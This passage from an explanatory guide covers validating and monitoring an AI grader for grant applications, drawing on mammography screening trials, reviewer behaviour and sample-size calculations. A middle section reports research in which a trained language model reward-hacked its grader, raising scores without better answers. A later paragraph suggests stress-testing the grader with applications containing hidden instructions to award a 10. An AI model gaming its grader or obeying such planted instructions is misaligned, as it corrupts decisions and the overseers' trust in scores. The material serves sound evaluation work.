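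Another cautious option is to let people decide first, then show them only the cases the AI alone flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,889 women in Scotland. After the usual double reading, the AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. People looked at these mammograms again, mostly for less than 30 seconds each, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The usual reading had found 106 cancers. Used this way, the AI could cause false alarms but could not cancel a recall the readers had already made.

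The researchers also used the AI's hidden results to simulate other arrangements, including one that would have included these extra reviews while reducing reading by up to 31%. They acknowledge that a simulation can't fully show how people would behave when working with the AI, and that theirs assumes readers do equally well when their workload changes.

### What reviewers do with the scores

Reviewers may follow a displayed score too readily, but they may also overrule it when it is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of overruling in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose later diagnoses they knew, and compared readings by two humans with readings by one human and Google's AI system. In both versions, a pair of human readers made the final decision on disputed cases.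 At one of the two centres, the pair also decided every case that either reader wanted to recall.

Of these women, 371 had cancers that the original screening did not find and that came to light later.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 14% | 33% |
| Recalled after the final decision | 6% | 8% |

*Share of the 371 later cancers, calculated from the results of Warren and colleagues.*

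A parallel comparison would have suggested that the AI could help catch a third of these cancers early, but most of that advantage disappeared once people had reviewed the flags. The readers had some reason to doubt the AI. They overruled its flags on 84 cancers, of all kinds, whose location was known, and in 36 of these the AI had failed to mark the right place. Overruling also removed most of the false alarms, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The final decisions affected no patients, so readers might act differently in a clinic.

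The same problem can occur with language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors who could not scored 74%. An organisation that plans to show reviewers a grader's scores therefore has to test the reviewers and the grader together.

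Long use of a grader may also weaken the reviewers' own judgement. Sánchez cites a study of 19 specialists in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during bowel examinations. The share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, the human judgements an organisation uses to check its grader could get worse as it relies on the grader.

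### How authors and models adapt

During a shadow run, applicants write for human reviewers because the grader's scores don't count. They may write differently once those scores matter. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with bonuses for the best captions. They randomly assigned each worker to be told that ChatGPT would grade the captions or that a graduate student would.

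Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than workers who expected human graders (251 characters on average, against 229) and pasted text into more of them (20.1%, against 10.4%). At equal length, both ChatGPT and human graders gave lower marks to the captions written for ChatGPT. Without adjusting for length, human graders slightly preferred those captions, while ChatGPT preferred the ones written for people. The experiment therefore leaves some doubt about the effect on overall quality, but it clearly shows that workers changed how they wrote. A shadow run would have tested the grader only on captions written for people.

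Applicants may also present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that they emphasise their analytical side because they believe AI values it. University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) reports that the work covered 12 studies and 13,342 participants, and that people played down their creativity and emotional intelligence. A grader could therefore select different people even if it had matched human reviewers perfectly in the shadow run.

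Language models can adapt far more thoroughly when a grader's scores are their training reward. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

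At first both scores rose. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 22 points from its peak. The model was learning to raise its score from GPT-4o-mini without giving better answers. Claude, the stronger grader, may misjudge individual answers, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. A bias that varied with the answers could, though Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and formulaic.

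Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step reduced the problem, because no single trick worked every time. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from about 50% to 57%, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

Good agreement before training gives limited protection against reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria before training. The researchers then trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Among the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to give credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

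With a better grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A good result before training is therefore still useful. But even with this grader, models that judged the answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answers over the trained model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise, and the rubric did not penalise this enough. A team that trains a model against a grader should have people compare whole answers without the rubric throughout training.

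### Whether results improve: the Swedish mammography trial

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that medical AI should be judged by whether the changes it causes in care help patients. A silent trial can't measure this because it causes no changes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that 74.1% had results in a positive direction, but good technical performance often failed to improve care. In one trial, an AI system found many more diagnoses that might be missing from patients' records than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and measures of quality did not improve. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that the systems with real benefits led directly to a specific, simple action.

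*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind in breast screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system also helped them spot suspicious areas.

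| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Results of the Swedish trial. The first row is from an earlier analysis that Sánchez describes.*

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a screening that did not find them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show a reduction. It did show that the AI arrangement was unlikely to be much worse, because the 18% upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

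Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

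Parallel reading can show which interval cancers an AI system would have flagged. In the stored-image part of their study, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system flagged 25% of them. But nobody recalled those women, so parallel reading can't show whether radiologists would have acted on the flags, or whether a radiologist reading alone with AI would have missed other cancers. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of the AI, the radiologists' response to it and the change in the number of readers, but could not separate these effects because all three occurred in the same group.

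Many organisations fund too few projects to run such a trial. Suppose half the projects the foundation funds succeed, and it wants to know whether using the grader raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 385 funded projects in each group. A smaller foundation would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether the panel thinks it is seeing better applications.

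### Releasing the grader in stages

The grader should first be used live where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The foundation could start with a single criterion, such as whether the budget is complete, or with its smallest grants. Before that, it should test the grader on difficult inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends such stress tests during silent evaluation, for example with badly distorted images. For a grader of applications, the equivalent could be a very long text, or one containing hidden instructions to award a 10. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital project that used the results of its shadow run to choose the AI system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

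People should continue to review the applications with the highest and lowest scores after release. Some of the highest-scoring applications are overrated, and these are likely to include some from applicants who have learned how to get high scores from the grader. The foundation should also keep taking random samples of all applications to catch strong ones with middling scores. Reviewers should score the sampled applications without seeing the grader's scores and, if possible, without knowing which applications are in the sample.

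If the gap between grader and reviewers still has a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a half-point change in its average takes about 46 applications. At 15 applications a month, the foundation would notice in about three months. Changes involving rare cases take longer to detect. At the rate the company found in its shadow run, 300 random unflagged conversations would contain only two or three severe ones, so one month's count could double by chance. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in their silent run and recommend combining results over rolling periods.

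### Choosing the size of a fixed check set

A random sample of new cases is slow to reveal a change in the grader itself. It is faster to score a fixed check set, such as Sunkavalli's 20 essays, with both the old and the new version. The number of cases the set needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the paired differences)² / (shift)²

If the paired differences (the changes in score on each case) have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a half-point shift takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.5² = 70.6, or about 71 cases. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real shift of that size, at 80%.

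| Average shift | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 | 24 |
| 0.5 points | 71 | 95 |
| 0.25 points | 283 | 379 |

*Size of the check set when paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. A t-test needs about two more cases than the formula gives.*

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many cases. Before building the set, the foundation should decide the smallest shift that would change its decisions. It should also keep these cases out of any work on the prompt.

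The average score can stay the same while individual decisions change. If a fifth of applications are strong, a random set of 71 contains only about 14 of them. A new version of the grader could lower the scores of the strong applications by two points and raise the rest by half a point with almost no effect on the average. The foundation should add extra strong applications, report them separately and count how many cross the threshold. It still can't use the check set to detect changes in what applicants write, because the cases in the set never change.

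### Returning to shadow mode

A new model, a revised prompt or a different mix of cases is a reason to put the grader back in shadow mode, with people making the decisions until a new comparison is complete. An upgrade can improve one kind of result and leave another unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. In the Swedish trial, a second radiologist read the exams that got the highest score, so a new version would change which women got two readers.

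Equipment can also affect a system's results. In the stored images that Kelly and colleagues studied, Google's system would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same maker. For the foundation, a new application form or a call for proposals in an unfamiliar field could have a similar effect.

There is little evidence on how well organisations do any of this. El Arab and colleagues found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and rules for retiring medical AI, but few direct studies of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire it. The foundation should write down which results will lead it to suspend the grader, such as a half-point shift on the check set, and name the person who can make that decision. The foundation also has to keep enough trained reviewers to take over. If it lets them go as soon as the grader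 is live, it will have nobody to score the random sample and will be unable to return to shadow mode.
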